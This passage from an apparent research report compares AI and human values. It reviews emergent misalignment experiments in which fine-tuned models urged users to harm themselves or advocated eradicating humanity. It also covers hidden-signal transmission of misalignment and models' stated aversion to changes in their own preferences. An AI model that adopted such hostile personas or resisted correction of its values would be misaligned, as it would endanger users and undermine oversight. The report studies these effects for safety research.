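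On the opposing view, AI systems that learn from human text will have values far closer to human values than randomly drawn ones would be. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give an especially specific version of this view in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They propose that a model may learn many personas, or characters with consistent traits, while it learns to predict text. Later training can strengthen a persona that makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Since a persona covers a broad range of behaviour, strengthening it also changes how the model acts in situations that the later training never included.

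If this is right, later training partly selects among characters that people have already written about. Nearly all possible sets of preferences match no such character, so the result is not a random draw from them. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that predicting what a character will say doesn't require sharing the character's goals, just as an actor can play a saint without being one. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists Joe Carlsmith among the critics of their book. Judging by its title, his response is about how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for it to be safe. Human likeness alone would not make an AI safe, because the characters in human writing include sadists and tyrants.

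### Coherent preferences, and what they are preferences of

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have anything like values by giving 23 models pairs of outcomes and asking which one they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

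They then looked for a utility function that fitted these choices. In their model, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and some random variation $\sigma_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If $x$ is one unit better on average and both variations are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

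The more capable a model was, the better a single utility function fitted its choices. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. These models' preferences over gambles also matched the average utility of the possible results more closely than smaller models' did. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities predicted free answers fairly well but far from perfectly.

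The models' utilities also became more similar as capability rose. Mazeika and colleagues measured this with the cosine between two models' utilities, which is essentially this report's measure of agreement. If each model's utilities were an independent random direction in 500 dimensions, the cosine would nearly always be within 0.1 of zero, however capable the models were. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the similarity comes from overlapping training text. The similarity is evidence against independent random draws, but it doesn't show that the models' utilities resemble our reflected preferences.

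Some of the preferences differed sharply from what most people would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, based on its choices between different numbers of lives. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, larger models tended to disfavour outcomes that would give an AI system coercive power.

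Even the exchange rate for lives is not an example of opposed values. Suppose that we value Japanese and American lives equally and that a model gives Japanese lives ten times as much weight as American ones. If the numbers of lives saved in the two countries vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the model's preferences and ours is about 0.77. The model is badly biased, but it still gives American lives positive weight, whereas an opposed model would give them negative weight.

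A serious weakness of the method is that the answers may depend on the form of the question. A model that can reply only "A" or "B" cannot answer "no preference" or refuse to compare the options. If it always picks the first option, swapping the order makes it look indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, when asked directly, may deny preferring one country's people to another's. They take the forced choices to reveal a hidden bias. But the denial is also a stated preference, and it is not obvious why only one kind of answer should count as the model's real values.

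To compare models with politicians, researchers in the same study had Llama 3.3 simulate more than 30 political figures and party averages, and computed utilities for each in the same way. One model can therefore produce many sets of preferences, depending on whom it is simulating. A coherent utility function might describe the assistant character that a model usually plays, and the model could play a very different character after some further training.

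### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that a little further training can be enough to misalign a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they continued its training, on 6,000 examples of requests for programming help and replies containing code with security flaws. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or how to treat people.

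They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that some of its replies told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly or advocated eradicating humanity. In work of this kind, a second language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish.

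Even after the training, most answers were not misaligned, and the rate of misalignment depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

The most informative control used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. With this version, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain the change. A likelier explanation is that the model learned to behave like the sort of character who would secretly give bad code to someone who had asked for help, as the assistant did in the original examples.

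Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every area, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money fast. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training responded much like the ordinary one, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on damage to that training.

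Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, although a score for each answer carries far less information than a complete example of bad advice. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. Similarly, as noted earlier, a system that already has a description of our values needs few extra bits to reverse them. Here, though, the training may produce a bad character rather than an exact reversal of our values.

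### Finding the persona inside the model

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a concept can correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training. They strengthened each one to see whether it made the model misaligned, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

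They called the most powerful of these the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models made their answers less misaligned. Several of the others involved sarcasm or satire. Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning rewarded them for bad answers.

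Nadaf tested whether a structure like this exists before the bad training begins. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model, read the same response twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. He did this in four unrelated areas and extracted four directions for each from a 5,120-dimensional space. The sets of directions from different areas had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets would score about 0.0008.

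Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding a random direction at the same strength had no such effect. In a related study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

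Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that one can block only the broad effect. Nadaf also worked with a single model that had already gone through assistant training, so the persona structure might come from human text, from the later training or from both. Wang and colleagues' finding about quotations from fictional characters makes human text a plausible source, but it doesn't rule out the later training.

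### How well the results hold up

Attempts to repeat these experiments have given mixed results. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, whose internal numbers are public, on 13 datasets, and tested each with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out items from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they measured the change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

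$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

If half of a model's answers are deceptive before fine-tuning and three quarters are afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.5. The average $\Delta$ across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size.

The two most recently released models changed least. Developers may have become better at preventing the effect, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have changed less because their fine-tuning method left large parts of its unusual architecture untouched. At the other extreme, Ministral-3-14B lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

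In this study, training on Betley and colleagues' original dataset of insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, averaged over the eight models, although it did make the models' answers more discriminatory. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the difference between the insecure code and the version for a security course. In his experiment, models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the security-course version. The first step of training pushed models slightly more towards misaligned answers with the insecure code, but this difference didn't appear in the trained models' answers.

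The training method also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared fine-tuning methods on the larger Qwen2.5-32B and found a low rate of misaligned answers, though across a broad range of subjects. There is strong evidence that narrow bad training can cause broad misalignment, particularly training on harmful advice. The evidence is weaker that training on insecure code generally does so, or that apparent intent decides the outcome.

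Wang and colleagues found the change easy to undo. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in a model trained on insecure code, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between risky and safe financial advice. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B recovered within about 40 examples and at first seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. They also found that the abrupt internal changes earlier work had linked to misalignment did not reliably occur alongside it.

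Misalignment can also spread through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the rest could also become misaligned, and checking its training data for hostile content would not have revealed the problem.

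### How close a hostile character may be

If training picked an AI system's values at random from a space with 100 dimensions, they would almost never be strongly opposed to reflected human values. Nadaf's random directions roughly matched this prediction, since pushing the activations along them did not make the system hostile. Fine-tuning on bad advice, however, tends to push a system in a non-random direction, towards whatever makes bad advice more likely. In a system that has learned from human text, that may be a character who is bad in many other ways.

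In such systems, a small amount of training may therefore be enough to turn a benign character into a hostile one, or the reverse. Human text probably makes this possible, because a writer who describes kindness well can usually describe cruelty too. The same text also makes parallel values more likely than they would be if values were drawn at random. Learning from humans thus seems to make orthogonal values less likely and both parallel and opposed values more likely, though we can't tell from the experiments how much more likely each becomes.

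Misaligned answers are still a poor measure of opposed values. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical actions. Someone who recommends robbing a bank may only want the money, and someone who wants to rule the world may not care whether its inhabitants suffer. These motives are selfish or reckless, and the harm is a means or a side-effect. A call to eradicate humanity is more hostile, but still differs from wanting people to live in misery. Domingues and colleagues' eight behaviours include hallucination (stating false information as fact) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), neither of which requires ill will.

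A hostile answer also does not show that a model has a stable goal. The same model usually gives acceptable answers to other questions, and sometimes to the same question on another attempt. A future agent with opposed values would have to pursue them consistently, through long plans and in situations its training never covered, but the experiments mostly test single replies.

Current models are probably very different from any AI system that could control the far future. Developers might train later systems much more by trial and error and much less on human text. The personas in that text would then have less influence on the systems' values, and the alien goals that Yudkowsky and Soares predict would be more likely. Even a system with a benign character might behave differently once it had options that nobody has written about.

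How easily a character can change also matters less if the changes stop at some point. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower desirability ratings than smaller models to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. They stress that this doesn't mean present models actively resist changes to their values. But if a much more powerful system did resist them, a few hundred good examples might no longer correct it, and the character it had then could last a very long time.

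## How opposed values or opposed outcomes could arise

Values drawn at random from a large space of possible preferences are almost never opposed to ours, so if future agents' values are opposed to ours, something probably made them that way. The cause could be human cruelty and hatred, or a software error that reverses a machine's goal. Agents can also produce outcomes we would hate without valuing them, for instance by carrying out a threat after nobody gave in to it.

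### Cruelty in a society with laws

Some people already want others to suffer. In an appendix, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider what would happen if current human values broadly carried over into the future. They think most people would, other things being equal, prefer all humans and animals to be happy, and that fewer people have a comparable general wish for suffering. As evidence, they point out that societies have rules against hurting others (or at least some others) but not against helping them. Humans do cause a lot of suffering, but mostly out of indifference or laziness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that all of this is hard to quantify.

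Laws can stop some people who want to be cruel from acting on that desire. In one example, 5% of a society wants to inflict suffering on a powerless group, and the other 95% wants nobody to do so. Many such societies would outlaw the cruelty, so fewer than 5% of people would commit it. If the law deterred four in five of those who wanted to, the share would fall to 1%.

This works only while cruel people are a minority and nobody is above the law. If one person, picked at random, ruled the society and made its laws, there would be a 5% chance that the ruler was cruel, and nothing would restrain a cruel ruler. The expected share of power held by people who use it cruelly would rise from 1% to 5%. If cruel people were three times as likely as others to become the ruler, that share would be about 14%.

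### Malevolent people in power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, suspect that malevolent people rise to power unusually often. They call people malevolent if they clearly show high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (taking pleasure in others' pain). Hitler, for example, had a film made of the executions of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944. According to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

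People high in Machiavellianism or narcissism are often obsessed with power or fame, which may help explain why malevolent people seek high office. The most dangerous of them may also be the hardest to spot. Many studies of psychopaths use prison inmates, but a malevolent person with good self-control has no reason to see a therapist and may never commit a crime that anyone detects.

Althaus and Baumann worry most about a malevolent ruler with very advanced technology. Past dictators died, and rivals or foreign powers limited what they could do. A dictator who controlled obedient AI systems and could copy his mind into a computer might rule forever, with nobody able to restrain his sadism.

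They give no probability for this, and they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider long-term risks fairly weak. Historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain the harm better than personality does. But they also mention leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose within an autocratic system but pursued relatively beneficial policies. If personality made no difference, we would not expect rulers with similar powers to act so differently.

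Most malevolence is not opposition in the sense used here. A Machiavellian ruler who starves a province to stay in power has a self-regarding preference, and the hunger is a means or a side effect. Of the four traits, only sadism is directed at suffering itself, and even a sadist's preference may be self-regarding. If he wants only the pleasure of watching people suffer, a convincing simulation in which nobody feels anything would satisfy him just as well, so better technology could make his wishes harmless. But a sadist who wants victims to really suffer, even if he never sees it, has an opposed preference that no such simulation can satisfy.

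AI systems might also become malevolent without any malevolent human being involved. Althaus and Baumann suggest that psychopathy and sadism can be useful in certain circumstances, since these traits evolved in some people. Training many AI systems by having them compete with each other could reward similar traits. This route differs from the one in the emergent misalignment experiments, where bad examples brought out a hostile character.

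### Fanaticism and punishment

*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes sadists, who may enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may believe that inflicting it is morally good. It considers fanatics perhaps the greater worry. Someone who hurts people for pleasure may know that it is wrong, and other people usually want to stop him, whereas fanatics can recruit followers by appealing to justice.

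*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It lists the ten deadliest cases of intentional mass killing since 1800 and identifies fanaticism as a major cause of eight. The ten cases account for 68% of the deaths in the 116 events that killed more than 100,000 people. Some of the list's choices are debatable, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries, and the death tolls are uncertain.

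Deaths are an imperfect measure of what fanatics ultimately want. The Khmer Rouge or the Red Guards may have killed to create what they thought would be a perfect society, in which case killing was a means to something many people would value. The essay measures deaths because they are easier to count than misery, and intentional deaths because they reveal more about people's aims than famines and accidents do. According to the essay, natural and accidental harm is still more common than intentional harm, but this will probably change as technology gives powerful agents more control and lets them prevent the harms that nobody wants.

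Its evidence about punishment bears more directly on opposed preferences. A survey asked 1,084 people whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% gave all three answers.

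If the survey divided its respondents evenly between the six countries, each country had about 180, so a result of 12% could easily be off by five percentage points. Respondents also didn't have to act on their answers. Some may have been affirming a religious doctrine about divine justice, and might be horrified if asked to help build a place of endless punishment. Still, the combination of answers makes carelessness a less likely explanation, and the results suggest that a wish for endless punishment isn't confined to a few extremists.

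Such people can agree with us about nearly everything else. Suppose we want all of 100 people to flourish, and future agents want the same for 99 of them but want the other one to suffer. If both parties care equally about each person, and the people's fates vary independently, the correlation between their preferences is (99 - 1)/100, or 0.98. By that measure, the agents' values are almost perfectly parallel to ours. But if they ruled a trillion people, ten billion would be in torment. Values can therefore correlate highly with ours and still include an opposed preference that matters enormously, particularly to someone with a disvalue-focused view.

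Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main reason for optimism about future agents is that those agents may reflect well. Reflection could correct a fanatic's factual mistakes, such as belief in a conspiracy that never existed, and raise doubts about whether anyone deserves infinite punishment for finite crimes. But fanatics are certain they are right, so they see no need to reflect. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that some fanatics might endorse their existing values even after idealised reflection. Many followers, though, are ordinary people looking for meaning or going along with a group, and many of them can change.

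Whether fanatics will have much influence is also uncertain. They now control only a small share of the world's economic output. They reason badly, and their intolerance makes it hard for them to form broad coalitions. But they are willing to seize power by force, and upheaval tends to help them. Crawford likewise notes that fanatical ideas have less appeal in peaceful and prosperous times, but offer a simple story and a strong sense of belonging when people are afraid. Fanatics could do great harm even if they permanently held only a small part of space, because they could punish whomever they liked there.

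### Reversed goals

An AI system with a reversed goal would be the purest case of opposition, because it would want the worst outcome on every issue covered by its description of our values. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a small version of this at OpenAI, where a bug reversed the sign of the reward while a language model was being trained on people's ratings of its text. The bug also reversed a term meant to keep the model's writing close to natural language, so the model stayed fluent instead of producing gibberish. The raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished.

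The model did no harm, and anyone who read its output could see that something was wrong. Developers would probably notice a similar mistake in a more capable system if they tested it before giving it any power. An error that reversed the goal after the tests would be harder to catch. The case still shows that a system can remain competent when its goal is reversed, and that instructions about what to avoid can lead it to produce exactly those things.

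Yudkowsky calls this kind of failure "shalt-not backfire". In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the entry discussed earlier for its advice to keep AI designs far from any that would create fates worse than death, he considers a seemingly easy fix. Let $V$ represent our true values, and give the system the utility function

$$U = V + W,$$

where $W$ makes one harmless thing the worst possible outcome, such as a sheet of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. If a stray cosmic ray reversed the sign of $U$, the system would fill the universe with these sheets of paper. That would be no worse than filling it with paperclips, and much better than minimising $V$.

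However, a system capable of redesigning itself would probably remove $W$, which would end the protection. The only reason anyone would have to make the sheets of paper is that the system's own utility function singles them out, so deleting $W$ from its successor would make the outcome the system most dislikes less likely. Yudkowsky considers replacing the sheets of paper with some unimportant event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that deleting $W$ would not prevent it. The weight on $W$ would then have to be small enough that the system did not neglect everything else to prevent the event.

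His preferred solution is to leave the dangerous information out. An early system could carry out limited tasks and avoid all large effects on the world except those its operators had approved, so it would avoid terrible effects without needing a description of them. If people trained it with labelled examples, they could label both death and anything worse than death "bad", so that the labels would not single out the worst outcomes.

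Large language models seem to make this advice harder to follow, because their training text includes descriptions of what people most dread. This information can be in a model without being part of its goal, but an error or a hostile user could still lead the model to use it harmfully. Yudkowsky himself thinks that a system would bring about a fate worse than death only through a design error combined with bad luck, and that such a small target is relatively easy to avoid.

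### Nearly right values

Tomasik raises a related worry in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* (2018). He argues that an AI system with values close to ours could cause more suffering than one with completely different values. A paperclip maximiser has little use for sentient beings except as tools, but a system that shares some of our values may create huge numbers of such beings and get something important about their lives wrong.

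Suppose a system wants as many living minds as possible but does not care how they feel, and that giving a mind a good life takes ten times as many resources as keeping it alive in misery. With resources that could support a billion happy minds, it will support ten billion miserable ones. It does not want them to suffer and would accept happy minds if they took no more resources. Its values are partly parallel to ours, since we also value minds, and partly orthogonal, since it is indifferent to how those minds feel. If we consider a miserable life as bad as a happy one is good, the outcome is as bad as ten billion happy lives would be good, whereas a universe of paperclips with no minds would have zero value.

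Most near misses would probably be milder than Tomasik's case. A system with slightly wrong ideas about beauty or humour, for example, might create lives a little worse than they could have been. Tomasik's case requires the system to get right the values that lead it to create or preserve minds, but get wrong the values that protect them. Still, the case implies that making a system's values more similar to ours does not always improve the outcome, and that the last few corrections may matter most.

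### Threats

Agents whose values are orthogonal to ours could also create suffering to get something from agents who care about it. A paperclip maximiser might threaten to create miserable minds unless a benevolent civilisation gives it more metal, even though it gains nothing from the misery itself. This danger exists only where agents with different values coexist and at least some of them care about others.

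Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect agents to spend few resources in this way because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. Carrying out the threat uses up material that the maximiser could have made into paperclips, and the civilisation suffers a terrible loss, so both would do better to make a deal. Agents who are indifferent to each other's welfare can still prefer trade to a wasteful war, if they have good institutions for arranging trade. Trade between altruistic and indifferent agents could even make the future better.

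But people also know that wars are costly, and they still fight them. Suppose that a successful threat gains the threatener 10 units and that carrying out a failed one costs it 1 unit. If the target gives in with probability $p$, the threat is worth making when

$$10p > 1 - p,$$

which is true whenever $p$ is more than about 9%. A threatener who expects a 20% chance of success will therefore make the threat, and four times out of five the target will refuse. If the threatener then keeps its word, perhaps to protect its reputation, most such threats end in the outcome that neither party wanted.

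There is no reason to threaten a target that can prove in advance that it will always refuse. But this can be hard to prove, and each side may doubt that the other means what it says or overestimate its own strength. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics make such failures more likely because they are overconfident and regard compromise over sacred values as betrayal. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people are probably more willing than others to make threats. They cite a study that linked dark traits to "hard tactics" at work, including threats of punishment, although workplace disputes are very different from conflicts between civilisations.

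Threats give Yudkowsky another reason for caution about complete descriptions of our values. If a system aims at $V$ and is open to extortion, the most effective threat is to bring about whatever scores lowest on $V$. The harmless $W$ was meant to help here too, since extortionists would then threaten to make sheets of paper instead.

A deflection of this kind resembles a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the bargaining turns out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a 2026 agenda on the subject, which includes the question of why an agent might expect to do better by opting out of such changes. If agents would usually accept them, they could keep making threats without anyone suffering when the threats fail. Until we know whether they would, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's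 argument is a good reason to expect agents to look for alternatives to threats, but a weaker reason to expect that they will always find them.

### When benevolence is the problem

If your reflected preferences differ from most people's, others may work against you because they are doing what they believe is good, even if none of them is cruel, mistaken about their own values or trying to extort anything. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the future looks generally worse to someone in this position, since future agents will sometimes do the opposite of what that person would have wanted.

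Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of Tomasik, who takes seriously the possibility that there is sentience, and so suffering, in fundamental physics. Suppose that both he and future people came to care about this after reflection. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz report his view, future people would still be more likely to make physics more lively, as others might want more life in a barren landscape. Tomasik expects that he would oppose this on reflection. On this issue, he would therefore be better off if future people had no interest in the subject, because they would then have no such reason to interfere.

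How much such a disagreement matters depends on the size of the issue. Suppose that Tomasik and future people agree on nine issues and disagree about physics, and that the issues vary independently. If all ten matter equally to both parties, the correlation between their preferences is 0.8. If physics matters ten times as much as each of the others, because there is so much of it, the correlation is (9 - 100)/109, or about -0.83, which means their preferences are strongly opposed overall.

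Conversely, the survey respondents who would create a hell would see a future that forgives everyone as one in which powerful agents refuse to do justice. Whether agents count as opposed therefore depends on whose reflected preferences we use. Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave open whether people should keep their own view when most reflective and altruistic agents hold the opposite one. They mention Christiano, who is willing to discard judgements peculiar to him. Much of the conflict would disappear for someone like that, but not for someone who is confident that the majority is wrong.

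### Opposed preferences and opposed outcomes

These mechanisms differ in whether the agents value what we would hate for its own sake, and therefore in what might prevent the harm.

| Mechanism | Opposed preferences? | What might prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sadistic ruler | Yes, if the suffering itself matters to the ruler and not just the pleasure | Limits on power |
| Fanatical punishment | Yes, towards the people the fanatics condemn | Reflection, or limits on power |
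| Reversed goal | Yes, on everything the goal describes | Finding the error, or leaving the information out |
| Nearly right values | No | Adding the missing value, or making good lives cheaper |
| Carried-out threats | No | A credible refusal, or a deal that both sides trust |
| Unusual moral view | Yes, on the disputed issue | Agreement after reflection, or a compromise on other issues |

Intent to harm does not show that an agent's values are opposed to ours. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts risks of suffering on a cosmic scale by cause. The suffering may be an unintended result of pursuing some large goal, it may be intentional, or it may come from processes that no agent controls. A carried-out threat counts as intentional harm, as sadism does, even if the threatener would have preferred to make paperclips. If a system with nearly right values creates miserable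 minds, that harm counts as unintended.

The space of possible preferences is so vast that an agent drawn from it at random will almost certainly not want us to suffer. This argument is only about preferences, so it does not show that threats or near misses are unlikely. The agent may still find our suffering useful, or lose little by ignoring it.

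## What each relation implies for the value of the future

Agents can cause outcomes we would hate without wanting them, so the relation between their values and ours does not by itself tell us how good a future will be. In one very simple model, however, it does. Suppose that an outcome is a list of numbers, one for each issue, and that the agents can make each number positive or negative. We can treat the list as an arrow $x$. Resources are limited, so the arrow can have a length of at most 1, and agents who do more about one issue have to do less about others. Both parties score an outcome by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. If $f$ is the arrow of the future agents' weights and $r$ is the arrow of ours, both scaled to length 1, then

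$$U_F(x) = f \cdot x, \qquad U_R(x) = r \cdot x.$$

The agents get their highest score by pointing $x$ in the direction of $f$ and making it as long as possible, so they choose $x = f$. Our score for that outcome is

$$U_R(f) = r \cdot f = \rho,$$

which is the correlation between the two functions if all the possible outcomes are equally likely. Our own favourite outcome, $x = r$, would score 1. Agents whose preferences have a correlation of 0.7 with ours therefore give us 70% of the best we could have had. Orthogonal agents give us 0, and opposed agents give us -1, which is as bad as our best outcome is good.

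In this model, small differences in values lose us little because the scores add up. If we care equally about ten things and the agents care equally about nine of them, we still get about 95% of the value of our best outcome.

### When agents share most of our values

Now suppose that we care about three things that are worth little without each other, such as how happy people are, how free they are and how varied their lives are. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ measure these, our utility function might be the product $xyz$. The future agents care about happiness and freedom but not variety, so theirs is $xy$. If the three quantities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the two functions have a correlation of about 0.75.

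Under the linear model, we would expect three quarters of our best outcome. But if the agents have a fixed budget, so that $x + y + z = 1$, they will set $x$ and $y$ to 1/2 and $z$ to 0, and our score will be 0. We would have split the budget evenly and scored 1/27. The correlation drops to about 0.28 if we calculate it only over outcomes that use exactly the budget, but it is still positive even though we get nothing.

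In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that this is true of human values. He imagined a mind with almost all of our values except our dislike of repetition, which might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel as if it were making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. Yudkowsky claimed that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, but not that this holds for every value. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility more broadly, as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to importantly different outcomes when agents optimise for them to an extreme degree.

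*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) models the value of the whole future as a similar product of five factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, but one at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and the average is about 0.03. Fewer than 2% of futures score at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile. A future can do well on four factors and still lose most of its value because of the fifth, just as chronic pain can spoil an otherwise very good life.

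### Views that are hard to satisfy

Whether nearly right values are good enough depends on what we would want after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if, without a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes, hardly any futures would achieve most of the value the view considers possible. They call it "easygoing" if many would. On their scale, a future is half as good as the best feasible one if we would be indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the best one and extinction.

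In one possible future, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives on an Earth with thriving nature and little animal suffering, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Someone who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose may think this is close to the best we could hope for. But if value is proportional to the resources that produce it, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. To come close to the best possible future, they would also have to use nearly all of those galaxies' resources in the most valuable way, which might be very specific.

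We might try to avoid this result by setting an upper limit on how good a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views of this kind are still fussy. For example, suppose that one star system of happy people gets us more than halfway to the upper limit, and that we count good and bad things separately but in the same way. Then one star system of bad things gets us more than halfway to the lower limit. So a civilisation could fill every reachable galaxy with happy people and still lose most of the achievable value because of one miserable star system.

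We could instead subtract the bad things from the good before applying the limit. This makes the view easygoing, but it has an odd consequence. A future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things would be no better than extinction, because the two would cancel out. Adding one more star system of good things would then make that future nearly ideal.

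A future that achieves only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be sad. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing it as barren or hollow, since our own world with all its harm and pain removed might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. So if future agents' values are only partly parallel to ours, fussiness is a reason to expect large missed opportunities, but it does not show that we would regret such a future's existence.

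### How close is close enough?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small differences in values would be catastrophic. Reflection could lead different people, or even the same person, to different values, so she treats our reflected values as a region rather than a point. She argues that if an AI system's values fall within that region, its control of the future should be no worse for us in expectation than control by other humans.

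She also thinks Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of error. They show that we can lose nearly everything if agents give one of our values no weight, but not that we would lose much if they got every weight slightly wrong. By the same reasoning, we could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks human. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, while a system that learned them from many examples probably would not.

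We can test this in the product model by letting the agents care about variety, but less than we do. Let their utility function be $xyz^c$, where $c = 1$ gives our own function and $c = 0$ gives the agents who don't care about variety. With the same budget, the results are:

| Weight on variety, $c$ | Budget spent on variety | Correlation with our preferences | Share of our best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
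| 1 | 33% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.97 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.83 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.76 | 3% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 0% |

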